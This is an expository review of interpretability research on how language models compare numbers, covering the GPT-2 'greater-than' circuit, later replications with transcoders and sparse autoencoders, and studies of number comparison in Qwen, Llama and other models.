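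On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, invalid endings received at most about 9% on average. The model's top prediction was always valid. Cutoff sharpness is limited because the valid endings share the probability. If 90% of it were spread evenly over the next 15 to 20 years, each year would get only about 5%.

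GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the model has learned how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last. The behaviour they set out to explain is therefore a preference for years that are later than the start year, but not much later. The probability difference measures only the preference for later years.

### Working back from the answer

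The search used path patching, which needs a corrupted version of each prompt. Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, giving "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally raises the probability of endings above 32 now raises the probability of endings above 01. These include 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt, so the probability difference falls.

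Both versions of the prompt call for a later year, so the search can't find components that only recognise this.

The candidates were all 144 attention heads and all 12 MLPs. Hanna and colleagues number the layers from 0, so MLP 11 is the last one and a9.h1 is head 1 in layer 9. They worked backwards from the output:

1. They patched each component's direct path to the logits at the final position. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest effects, along with a9.h1.
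2. They patched paths that reach the logits through MLP 11. It depended mostly on the three MLPs before it.
3. They patched paths through MLP 10, both those that go straight to the logits and those that go on through MLP 11. MLP 10 depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
4. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and on a9.h1.
5. MLP 8 depended on six heads: a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8 and a8.h11.

The text of the paper puts seven heads in the circuit, but other lists differ. The captions to the figures on the heads' behaviour list a7.h11 and a8.h10, which are not among the seven. These are probably typos for a7.h10 and a8.h11, since the paper's appendix describes a7.h11 as outside the original circuit. A conference poster by Hanna and colleagues adds a6.h1 to the seven, as does a table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). But the paper's appendix describes a6.h1 as an extra head that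 GPT-2 uses only for a different kind of prompt, so its place in the circuit is doubtful and the list of seven is the safest.

Hanna and colleagues then investigated where the heads get their information. Corrupting the heads' values, which determine what they copy, destroyed the circuit's performance, while corrupting their queries and keys, which determine where they attend, reduced it by 15%. The values at the position of "32" came mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which build on the token's embedding.

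### What each part does

From the final position, the circuit's heads attend to the "32" in 1732. Under the logit lens, their outputs raise the logit of "32" more than that of any other token. This alone would give a wrong answer, because a valid ending must be above 32. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs can use it.

The table shows what each MLP writes and how much performance drops when the 01 prompt replaces its contribution along different paths.

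| Component | Output under the logit lens | Drop via the direct path to the logits | Drop via later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | A pattern centred on the start year, with no general preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Raises the endings above the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Raises the endings above the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 endings above the start year | Not given | No later MLPs |

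For the 1732 prompt, MLPs 9 and 10 favour endings from 33 to 99, while MLP 11 favours those from 33 to about 82, which helps limit how long the predicted war lasts. MLP 8 has little direct effect on the answer and matters mainly because the later MLPs use its output. It is unclear what MLP 8 adds to the information from the attention heads.

The logit lens leaves out a normalisation step that GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding, which could distort these patterns. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how the logits changed when they patched each direct path. They found the same patterns, with only the magnitudes differing.

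### Testing the circuit as a whole

To test whether these parts are sufficient, Hanna and colleagues fed the real prompt only through the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt through the rest of the model. The 01 prompt favours endings that are too early for the real one, yet the probability difference was still 72.7%, about 89% of the original value, and the cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they swapped the two prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

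The 89% figure is based on zero as the worst possible score, but a corrupted model scores well below zero because it gives more probability to endings that are too early than to correct ones. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, measured a score of −40.3% for a fully corrupted GPT-2. On a scale from −40.3% to 81.7%, the circuit recovers about 93% of the behaviour and the rest of the model about 3%, though this comparison is rough because their prompts were slightly different.

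Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size in similar layers. Performance was very low if the alternative circuit shared no heads or no MLPs with the original. If it preserved at least one path from the start year through a head and an MLP to the logits, performance improved with each additional shared component. They also extended the original circuit back to the token embeddings by adding the early MLPs and heads. The extended circuit had a probability difference of 71.5%, only slightly lower than the original's.

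### Why one neuron is not enough

MLP 10 has the largest direct effect on the answer, but none of its 3,072 neurons can compute the greater-than comparison alone.

Through the unembedding matrix, a neuron's fixed output vector becomes a fixed pattern of increases and decreases over the possible endings. The start year can change only the activation. For a start year x and an ending y,

contribution to the logit of y = activation(x) × pattern(y)

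Suppose that a neuron's pattern over the endings 20, 40, 60 and 80 is −2, −1, 1, 2, and that its activation is 1 for the start year 30 and 3 for the start year 50:

| Start year | Activation | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 6 |

In both rows, the step from negative to positive lies between 40 and 60. This is right for a start year of 50 but wrong for 30, where the neuron pushes down the valid ending 40. A stronger activation makes the step bigger without moving it, so every row is a multiple of the same pattern and the table has rank one. "Greater than" needs a step that moves to the right as the start year increases, so the positive entries have to form a triangle.

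A single neuron whose pattern rises steadily from 00 to 99 can still rank every valid ending above every invalid one, whatever the start year. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 is roughly of this kind and always favours later endings. But a model that relied on this neuron alone would always give 99 a higher probability than 33, and the probability would not jump between 32 and 33 when the start year ends in 32.

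A moving step requires several neurons. Here are three with very simple behaviour:

| Neuron | Active for start years | Effect when active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 and later | Lowers the ending 20 by 1 |
| B | 50 and later | Lowers the ending 40 by 1 |
| C | 70 and later | Lowers the ending 60 by 1 |

Adding up their contributions gives the triangle:

| Start year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
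| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Every invalid ending now has −1 and every valid ending has 0. This table has three steps and needs three neurons. An exact table for all 97 start years would need nearly a hundred neurons, because no row is a combination of the other rows. Fewer neurons can only approximate it, with steps that are blurred or slightly misplaced.

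Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from each neuron in MLP 10 to the logits and found that most neurons had almost no effect. When they added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons, the result resembled "greater than", but imperfectly. With the top 100 or 200 neurons, the logits rose consistently from YY to YY + 1 for each start year YY.

The real neurons are less regular than A, B and C. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a clear pattern for the others. The tenth lowers all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century, when few endings are valid. Hanna and colleagues studied MLP 10 most closely, but they observed that the other MLPs also divide the comparison among many neurons.

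### An ordering that the model hardly needs

For A, B and C to work, the MLP's input would have to reflect whether the start year is above 30, 50 or 70. An ordered representation of years would make this easy, and GPT-2 seems to have one. When Hanna and colleagues reduced the input of MLP 8 to its two main dimensions, the start years appeared in order along a curve. The output of a7.h10, which is in the circuit, had the same structure, but the output of a7.h8, which is outside the circuit, did not. Much of the order is already present in the embeddings of the two-digit tokens, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there.

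Hanna and colleagues tested whether the MLPs use this order to compare years. Removing the main dimensions barely changed performance. They also used LEACE to erase whatever a linear probe could use to recover the start year from the heads' outputs. The probability difference fell noticeably, from 81.7% to 64.7%, but most of the behaviour survived.

There are at least two possible explanations. LEACE removes only linear information, so neurons, which respond nonlinearly, may still be able to detect the year. Alternatively, the order may matter less than it seems. A neuron could respond to "32" as one particular token and favour the endings that usually follow it, without encoding that 32 lies between 31 and 33. The ordered curve could then be mostly a by-product of how numbers occur in text. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so finding the circuit doesn't establish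 whether GPT-2 compares magnitudes at all.

### The same circuit on other prompts

If the circuit computes "greater than" in general, it should also work outside sentences about how long something lasted. Hanna and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of GPT-2's performance the original circuit recovered on a range of prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-2's behaviour | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
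| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers, correct | Recovers 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $17YY to $17" | Larger numbers, correct | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers, correct | Recovers 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers, wrong | Recovers over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrong | Recovers over 90% |
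| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Repeats YY, wrong | Not used |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Numbers on both sides of YY, often wrong | Not used |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | Often adds 1 instead of 2, wrong | Not used |

The price prompt is important because it has nothing to do with time. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a later analysis of 12 GPT-2 tasks, also groups the year and price versions into one family. For the rising sequence, GPT-2 used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, a7.h11 and a6.h1. Adding them brought the recovery to 90.3%.

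Given a prompt about when a war that ended in 1732 started, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 1732. Corrupting parts of the circuit improved its performance on such prompts, which is good evidence that the circuit causes the mistake. These prompts resemble the usual one in word order and numbers, and the model seems to respond to that resemblance without taking "ended" and "started" into account.

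Even random numbers can activate the circuit. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of random four-digit numbers from the same century, where any ending would be reasonable. After short sequences, the model mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers rose gradually, reaching half at 20 numbers. The same circuit was responsible, so GPT-2 seems to default to a number larger than the last one when it has little other information.

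Conversely, GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit for the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", although the circuit could complete it correctly, since any ending above YY would make the statement true. Instead, the model always repeats YY, using other heads and MLPs. Whether it uses the circuit therefore doesn't depend on the meaning of "smaller than". The 01 corruption couldn't reveal much about what activates the circuit, because it leaves the wording of the prompt unchanged. Hanna and colleagues list why the circuit activates in the wrong contexts as an open question.

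### Between a lookup table and arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues place the circuit somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. It could work as a lookup table, in which the heads deliver "32" and the MLPs use memorised associations to make endings after 32 more likely. The evidence for this is that the ordered representation has little demonstrated causal effect and that GPT-2 can't handle related operations such as "less than".

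On the other hand, GPT-2 uses the same components for sentences about wars and the prices of watches, which would be unexpected if it had merely memorised sentences about wars. It picks out the relevant number, detects (imperfectly) that a larger one should follow, and activates a dedicated mechanism. Even if that mechanism only retrieves memorised facts, the retrieval is fairly sophisticated.

The transfer results don't distinguish between these views, because every successful prompt uses the same two-digit tokens for its input and output. One shared lookup table for two-digit numbers would work equally well in prompts about wars and prompts about watches. A test with different tokens, such as number words, would be more informative.

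The circuit's structure also limits what it could be used for. Its neurons directly change the scores of the possible endings, so its output is a set of preferred tokens. The experiments give no evidence that GPT-2 separately computes whether one number is larger than another, which it would need to do to choose between two numbers in a prompt, as Qwen does.

### What later tools found in the circuit

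The year-span task has become a standard test for methods that find circuits automatically. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether a new method can reproduce known results. Researchers usually treat the 2023 circuit as the right answer, so the uncertainty about a6.h1 is a small practical problem.

O'Neill and Bui searched for the circuit's heads with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations using only a few features at a time. They trained it on the outputs of GPT-2's heads for just ten prompts. Half of the prompts were normal, and half had an impossible ending, such as a war that lasts from 2024 to a year in the 1900s. They then selected the heads whose strongest features differed between the two groups.

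The heads selected this way gave a probability difference of 76.5% when all other heads received corrupted input. The full model scored 77.0% on the same data, the circuit from earlier work 71.3%, and a random set of heads −37.9%. However, O'Neill and Bui list 40 heads for their circuit, more than a quarter of the model's heads, so its closeness to the full model's score is less surprising. The contrast between possible and impossible endings may also pick out heads that compare the two centuries. The 01 corruption can't detect these heads because it doesn't change the century. The method covers only attention heads, so it doesn't show how the MLPs make the comparison.

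A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few of its features active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies one to MLP 10 and confirms that this MLP is important and that a9.h1 supplies it with the start year. The features that varied most across start years were sensitive to two-digit numbers arriving through this head. This was true even in an analysis of the model's weights alone, without any prompt, although two-digit numbers make up just 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

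These features are active for start years in a certain range and make the endings after that range more likely. A handful of them recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. The rank-one argument also applies to features, since each one writes a fixed pattern. But a feature that covers a range of years is more efficient than a typical neuron, so a few features can produce a rough triangle.

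The full transcoder performed worse than the MLP it replaced, and adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature raised all endings about equally, so it didn't help distinguish valid endings from invalid ones.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the output weights of GPT-2's MLPs into 9,208 units and ranks them by their contribution to the task. A language model then labelled some of the top units based on the ordinary text that activated them most. It labelled one unit in layer 8 "quantity", and that unit was active in passages such as "not normally deeper than". This suggests that some of the components used in the task also respond to comparative wording, though one example from an automatically labelled unit is weak evidence.

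### Goodfire's replication

The most detailed re-analysis is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which replaces all of GPT-2's MLPs together and lets each feature write to every later layer. Goodfire looked for the features that most affected the model's ten most likely endings to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested those features on about 100 start years.

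Several of the most influential features promote large numbers almost regardless of the start year. One in layer 8 promotes endings above 12, and strongly promotes those above 60. In ordinary text, it is active before later years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. Another promotes endings above about 15 and is also active before prices, percentages and measurements. These features resemble the neuron in MLP 10 that always promotes later endings.

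Other features are much narrower. One responds only to start years between 6 and 14 and promotes endings from 10 to about 30. Another responds only to 11 and promotes endings close to 11. Goodfire notes that these features resemble special cases in a lookup table more than the neurons in the original study did. Because the search started from 1711, it had little chance of selecting features for other start years. Goodfire suspects that many similar features exist, each for its own narrow range. That would support the lookup interpretation, but nobody has counted them.

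Some influential features have no obvious connection with "greater than":

- One raises even endings and lowers odd ones when the start year is odd. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".
- One raises multiples of 5.
- One responds mainly to start years ending in 1 and raises endings in 2.
- One favours small numbers and thus works against the task. It ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

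These features may help determine which of the valid years GPT-2 prefers, which the probability difference does not measure. This would explain why they are influential in Goodfire's analysis, which looked at individual endings, but absent from the original analysis.

Many features affected the logits in ways that didn't match the text that activated them. The layer 8 feature, for example, seemed to track the largest year in real passages, but its effect on the task hardly depended on the start year. Goodfire suggests that looking at each feature in isolation misses how features interact, and that combining results from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The transcoder also only approximates the model, so some of these features may come from the method rather than the model.

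### The task in other models

The circuit's exact location is specific to GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, has only six layers and so lacks the layers that contain MLPs 8 to 11. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), it retains 87.7% of the greater-than performance. (The paper's list of heads in the original circuit doesn't match that of Hanna and colleagues, so its claims about individual heads are less reliable.)

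*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked when the greater-than ability appears in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task after about the same amount of text. The ability appeared just after induction heads, which continue repeated patterns and form at around 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", emerged at about the same time. They could help create the cutoff just above the start year.

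Larger Pythia models used larger circuits for the greater-than task (correlation 0.9). Individual heads also changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head lost that role towards the end of training and another head took it over, while performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues showed for a different task that the overall algorithm stays the same through such changes, but they didn't test this for greater-than. They also note that the general role of the relevant MLPs is still poorly understood.

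Different model families may solve the task in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that use about a billion parameters per token. In each, Xu selected five heads by how strongly they attended to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo 1B, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any of them. In OLMoE, the heads that mattered most for the task attend to the previous token.

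## How larger models compare two written numbers

The circuit in GPT-2 raises the scores of later years, but its task doesn't require comparing two numbers in the prompt. Hindupur and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a comparison, based on how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of y1 and y2 is". Their prompt begins with a solved example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", to show the answer format. Qwen answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

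They break the computation down into five steps:

1. By layer 13, the size of the first number lies along one direction, u, at the first number's position.
2. In layer 14, attention head 14 copies this size to the second number's position, where it lies along another direction, v1. The second number's own size lies along a third direction, v2.
3. The residual stream adds the two together, so one vector now contains both sizes.
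4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers, each within a limited range.
5. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these partial results into one answer, which a single direction then carries.

The answer at this stage is a position, "first" or "second". Later layers use it to retrieve the number itself.

### One direction inside a curve

When Hindupur and colleagues plotted the layer 13 activations for the first number along two of their main directions of variation, the numbers formed a curve. Even so, there can be a single direction along which larger numbers always lie further on. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that also controls the answer.

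Each test case used three two-digit numbers more than 10 apart, such as 99, 61 and 12. The clean prompt contained (99, 61) and the corrupt prompt (12, 61). If a direction carries the size of the first number, copying the component along it from the clean run into the corrupt run should make the model treat the first number as the larger one and answer 12. Copying the component along u had this effect in 94% of 400 cases that DAS had not seen. DAS learned u from the answers alone, yet the component along u rises with the first number.

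The encoding is linear only in that it uses one direction. The spacing along that direction can be uneven, and Hindupur and colleagues summarise it with a logarithmic curve. Other tasks may depend on the curve itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a model that tracks the length of a line of text.

### Two numbers in one vector

Head 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is. After it has written its output, the relevant part of the vector at the second number's position is

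x = v1·f1(y1) + v2·f2(y2)

where f1(y1) and f2(y2) are the distances along the two directions. The directions have to differ. If both sizes lay along the same one, on the same scale, only their total would survive, and (60, 10) would look exactly like (10, 60). In Qwen, v1 and v2 are about 95 degrees apart, while u and v2 are much more closely aligned. Head 14 therefore changes the direction of the first number's size as well as its location.

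The table gives the IIA for patches at each stage. A patch counts as successful if the first digit of the model's answer is the predicted one.

| What the patch copies | IIA when the first number differs | IIA when the second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, after layer 13 | 0.072 | – |
| u, at the first number | 0.940 | – |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
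| v2 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v1, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v1, in the residual stream before the MLP | 0.710 | – |
| v1 and v2, as separate patches | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane that contains v1 and v2 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

Patching whole states gives the clearest evidence about timing because it involves no learned direction. When the prompts differ only in the first number, copying the whole state at the second number's position after layer 13 never changes the answer as predicted, but copying it after layer 14 does so in 82.5% of cases. Enough information about the first number to decide the answer therefore reaches the second number's position at layer 14.

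Patching only the plane that contains v1 and v2, which spans two of the 3,584 dimensions at that position, has almost the same effect as patching the whole state. Head 14 is probably not the only head involved, since patching v1 works better in the full residual stream (0.710) than in this head's output alone (0.460). That may also be why patching v1 and v2 separately works less well than patching the plane. Hindupur and colleagues consider the two results close enough to show that the model simply adds the two sizes.

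They also set the state's two coordinates in the plane to the average values for a chosen pair of numbers, such as 75 and 35, regardless of the numbers in the prompt. How often the model named the first number depended on where the state lay relative to the line where the two numbers are equal. This is stronger evidence than a successful swap between two prompts, because the state's position in the plane predicted the model's choices across a grid of values.

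Hindupur and colleagues first tried to learn the direction for v2 with DAS, but the result partly encoded which number was larger, so they used the main direction of variation instead. Some of the comparison may therefore be under way before layer 14, even if it isn't yet enough to change the answer.

### A position instead of a value

A patch along u changes which position counts as the maximum, not the value, as in the earlier example with (60, 10) and (3, 10). This holds for both first digits and complete answers, each with an IIA of 0.940.

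When the second number differs, patching the whole state after layer 13 produces the right first digit in 98% of cases but the right number in only 11.5%. For example, patching a state from (55, 70) into (55, 33) makes the model answer 30. The patched state, which sits at the last digit of the second number, seems to bring both the "0" of 70 and the information that the second number is larger, while the "3" still comes from the actual prompt. The full state thus contains part of the number's value, but the directions used in the comparison do not transfer it.

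### How a gated neuron can compare

A neuron in GPT-2 responds to one weighted sum of the residual stream. In many recent models, including Qwen, each neuron computes two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the calculation:

activation = Swish(gate) × input

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The gate and the input are both weighted sums. Swish leaves a large positive gate almost unchanged and turns a large negative gate into almost zero, so the gate determines where the neuron is active. The input can be positive or negative, so an active neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and a comparison needs both options.

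Here is an invented example. Let p be the first number divided by 10 and q the second number divided by 10. Both neurons have the input q − p, which is positive when the second number is larger. Neuron A has the gate p + q − 8, and neuron B has the gate 12 − p − q. (The constants can come from parts of the residual stream that are the same in every prompt.)

| Numbers | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
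|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 60) | −12.0 | +0.5 | −11.5 |
| (60, 80) | +12.0 | −0.5 | +11.5 |
| (30, 10) | +0.1 | −16.0 | −15.9 |
| (10, 30) | −0.1 | +16.0 | +15.9 |
| (65, 35) | −5.3 | −5.3 | −10.6 |
| (42, 41) | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Neuron A compares large numbers and hardly responds to small ones, while neuron B does the opposite. Outside its range, each neuron gives a very small output with the wrong sign, because Swish is slightly negative for negative gates. The sum of the two outputs has the right sign in every row. Its size also depends on the gap between the two numbers, so the pair (42, 41) gives only a weak signal that noise could easily reverse.

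The neurons in Qwen have more varied ranges. Neuron 9459 in layer 14 compares the numbers within a limited region of the plane, while neuron 6150 detects a region without comparing them. Other neurons can respond when the two numbers are close together. Hindupur and colleagues attribute these shapes to the product in the formula. Where the gate is open, the activation is roughly a quadratic function of the two sizes, so it can rise and then fall within a region.

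### Twelve neurons and one answer

To find the neurons, Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane of v1 and v2 while holding parts of the later network at their values from the unpatched run. If a patch stops working when an MLP is held fixed, that MLP was passing on the patch's effect. They found that the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 did this.

These two layers have 37,888 neurons. Hindupur and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the patch depended on each neuron, once for prompts that differed in the first number and once for prompts that differed in the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both times. Freezing these twelve significantly weakened the effect of the patch.

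The layer 15 neurons combine the outputs of the layer 14 neurons. Some layer 15 neurons are comparator neurons for the whole range of numbers. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is larger.

This second stage may be useful even though a straight line through the plane already separates the two outcomes. A weighted difference of the two sizes varies with the gap, so (99, 10) gives a far larger value than (52, 41). The network needs a nonlinear step to turn both into the same answer, "first". The layered comparison could provide that step, although Hindupur and colleagues did not test why the model uses it.

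DAS learned the direction that carries the result after layer 15 from cases where the first number differs. The direction has an IIA of 1.000 on those cases but only 0.655 when the second number differs. A direction that carried the complete answer should work equally well in both cases, so other parts of the state at the second number's position must also influence the choice.

### Can one direction do more than the whole state?

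In the first two rows of the IIA table, copying the whole state at the first number's position succeeds in 7.2% of cases, while copying only u, one of its 3,584 dimensions, succeeds in 94%. The whole state includes u, so copying the other dimensions must counteract the effect of copying u.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They do not discuss Qwen's number comparison, but they examine the kind of search that produced u. Let Δ be the difference between the clean and corrupt states, and let w be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. For small changes, copying the component along a direction d (of length one) changes the output by

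effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose that Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole difference changes the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.924, 0.383), changes it by 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. This effect is larger because the patch also moves the state 0.354 units along the second coordinate, where the two prompts did not differ. The direction at right angles has an effect of −0.207, which cancels the excess when the patch copies the whole difference.

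DAS usually rewards a patch for making the desired answer more likely, with no upper limit. It therefore tends to select directions with an excess effect, even if they don't isolate the variable more cleanly. The training of u used this kind of objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped DAS effects across six small models, mostly on tasks about grammar, facts and sentiment. Copying the whole state had no clear effect in the expected direction at 4,630 sites, but DAS still found one at 4,300 of them.

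A patch can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, as in Laird's three-unit network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports this illusion in real language models, though the researchers consider the residual stream less prone to it than the hidden layer of an MLP. They also give an example of a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the model, even though patching it had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Such an excess is therefore a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't rule out that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

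The existing checks on u are suggestive. Training from a second starting point gave nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.99), but a search for the largest effect could find the same misleading direction twice. The regular increase along u with the size of the number is better evidence, as is the head that reads from this position. The comparison with the whole state may also understate the whole state's effect, because the patch replaced only the state at the number's last digit and left the first digit from the corrupt prompt. Copying the whole state at both digits would be a better reference.

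The evidence at the second number's position is firmer, because the plane of v1 and v2 scores slightly less than the whole state there (0.810 against 0.825, and 0.948 against 0.985) and v2 did not come from DAS. Doubts about u therefore affect the account of how the model stores the first number more than the account of where it compares the two.

### What the number pairs leave out

The causal tests used numbers that differed by more than 10 and had different first digits. Hindupur and colleagues needed different first digits because they scored the first token of the answer. About 90% of two-digit pairs qualify, but a mechanism that compared only the tens digits would give the right answer in every test case. Qwen also answers correctly for 41 and 42, which share a tens digit, but these experiments can't show whether it uses the same twelve neurons for such pairs.

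For three-digit numbers, Hindupur and colleagues repeated only the analysis of how the model represents each number. Two training runs for u gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82, lower than with two digits, and IIAs of 0.86 and 0.80. They tested only maxima. When a prompt asks for the minimum, the model could use the same answer direction and select the other position, or it could use different components.

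None of these tests shows that the twelve neurons are necessary. Freezing them shows only that much of the plane's effect passes through them, and other paths might carry that effect without them.

### Late heads in six models

Bhardia and colleagues asked whether different models compare numbers in the same way. Their prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and their corrupt prompts swapped the two numbers, which switched the right answer between "Yes" and "No". For 100 prompt pairs, they patched one attention head at a time at the last position. The table gives each head's patching score in brackets, and "24.5" means head 5 in layer 24.

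| Model | Layers | Accuracy | Strongest heads | Next head | When "Yes" and "No" prompts separate at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 99.8% | 17.1 (0.32), 17.11 (0.28) | 15.9 (0.17) | In layer 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 99.8% | 24.5 (0.37), 24.7 (0.20) | 24.0 (0.07) | In layer 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 99.7% | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | In layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 99.7% | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | In layer 18 |
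| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 98.1% | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | Before layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 99.8% | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | Partly before layer 18 |

(The text of the paper names head 18.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, but its table of scores and the captions of its plots name 18.15, so 18.5 is probably a typo.)

The last column comes from plots of the activations along their two main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-3B, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it. The outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7 also separated the two sets of prompts. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these heads create the "greater than" signal instead of passing on an existing one. The same two heads ranked highest for numbers with two, four and eight digits.

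Bhardia and colleagues used path patching to trace the inputs and outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7. An earlier head, 20.12, influences both. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". The researchers therefore describe a circuit that splits into two branches, one for each answer.

They report similar branches in the other Qwen models, but the evidence for Qwen3-4B is doubtful. Its strongest head is 22.5, but the path patching results list 22.6, which isn't among the ten highest-scoring heads. The effects along those paths are at most 0.02, compared with 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B. The experiment may have tested the wrong head.

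In Llama and Gemma, the two groups of prompts were already distinct several layers before each model's strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these heads amplify a signal from elsewhere. They described the computation in both models as spread over many heads, so they did not trace its paths further.

The scores support this description for Gemma, where the top head barely outscores the second, but not for Llama, where the top head scores 2.6 times as much as the second. That ratio is only 1.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, so if a sharp drop after the first head or two shows that a circuit is localised, Llama meets the criterion better than Qwen2.5-7B does. Llama's distinguishing feature is the early separation of the prompts.

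### Why the two accounts of Qwen may agree

The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-7B. Hindupur and colleagues found the comparison in layers 14 and 15, while Bhardia and colleagues found no sign of its result until layer 18.

The two studies may not conflict, because they looked at different positions. In the first account, MLPs compare the numbers at the position of the second number. Only attention can then move the result to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Until the responsible head does this, the last position contains no trace of the result. Afterwards, the "Yes" and "No" prompts separate there. Bhardia and colleagues observed this pattern, so the late heads they identified may be carrying an answer that the model computed earlier. Neither study tested this explanation.

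Their argument that the heads create the signal relies on a plot of the activations at the last position just before the heads act. But the heads also read from earlier positions, which the plot doesn't cover. Even at the last position, a signal could lie outside the two directions plotted. In Qwen's layer 13, Hindupur and colleagues had to learn u with DAS because the main directions of variation had too little influence on the answer.

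Other findings fit the idea of a late transfer. With three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues found that head 20.27, in layer 20, collects the result at the last position. This head isn't among the top ten for the yes-or-no question, but selecting a number and choosing between "Yes" and "No" could well require different heads. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They ran DAS on Qwen3-4B-Base with questions about which of two measurements is larger, and found the strongest effects around the last token of the second measurement, before the end of the prompt. This evidence also depends on DAS, so the warning from Tanyel and Ayvaz applies to it.

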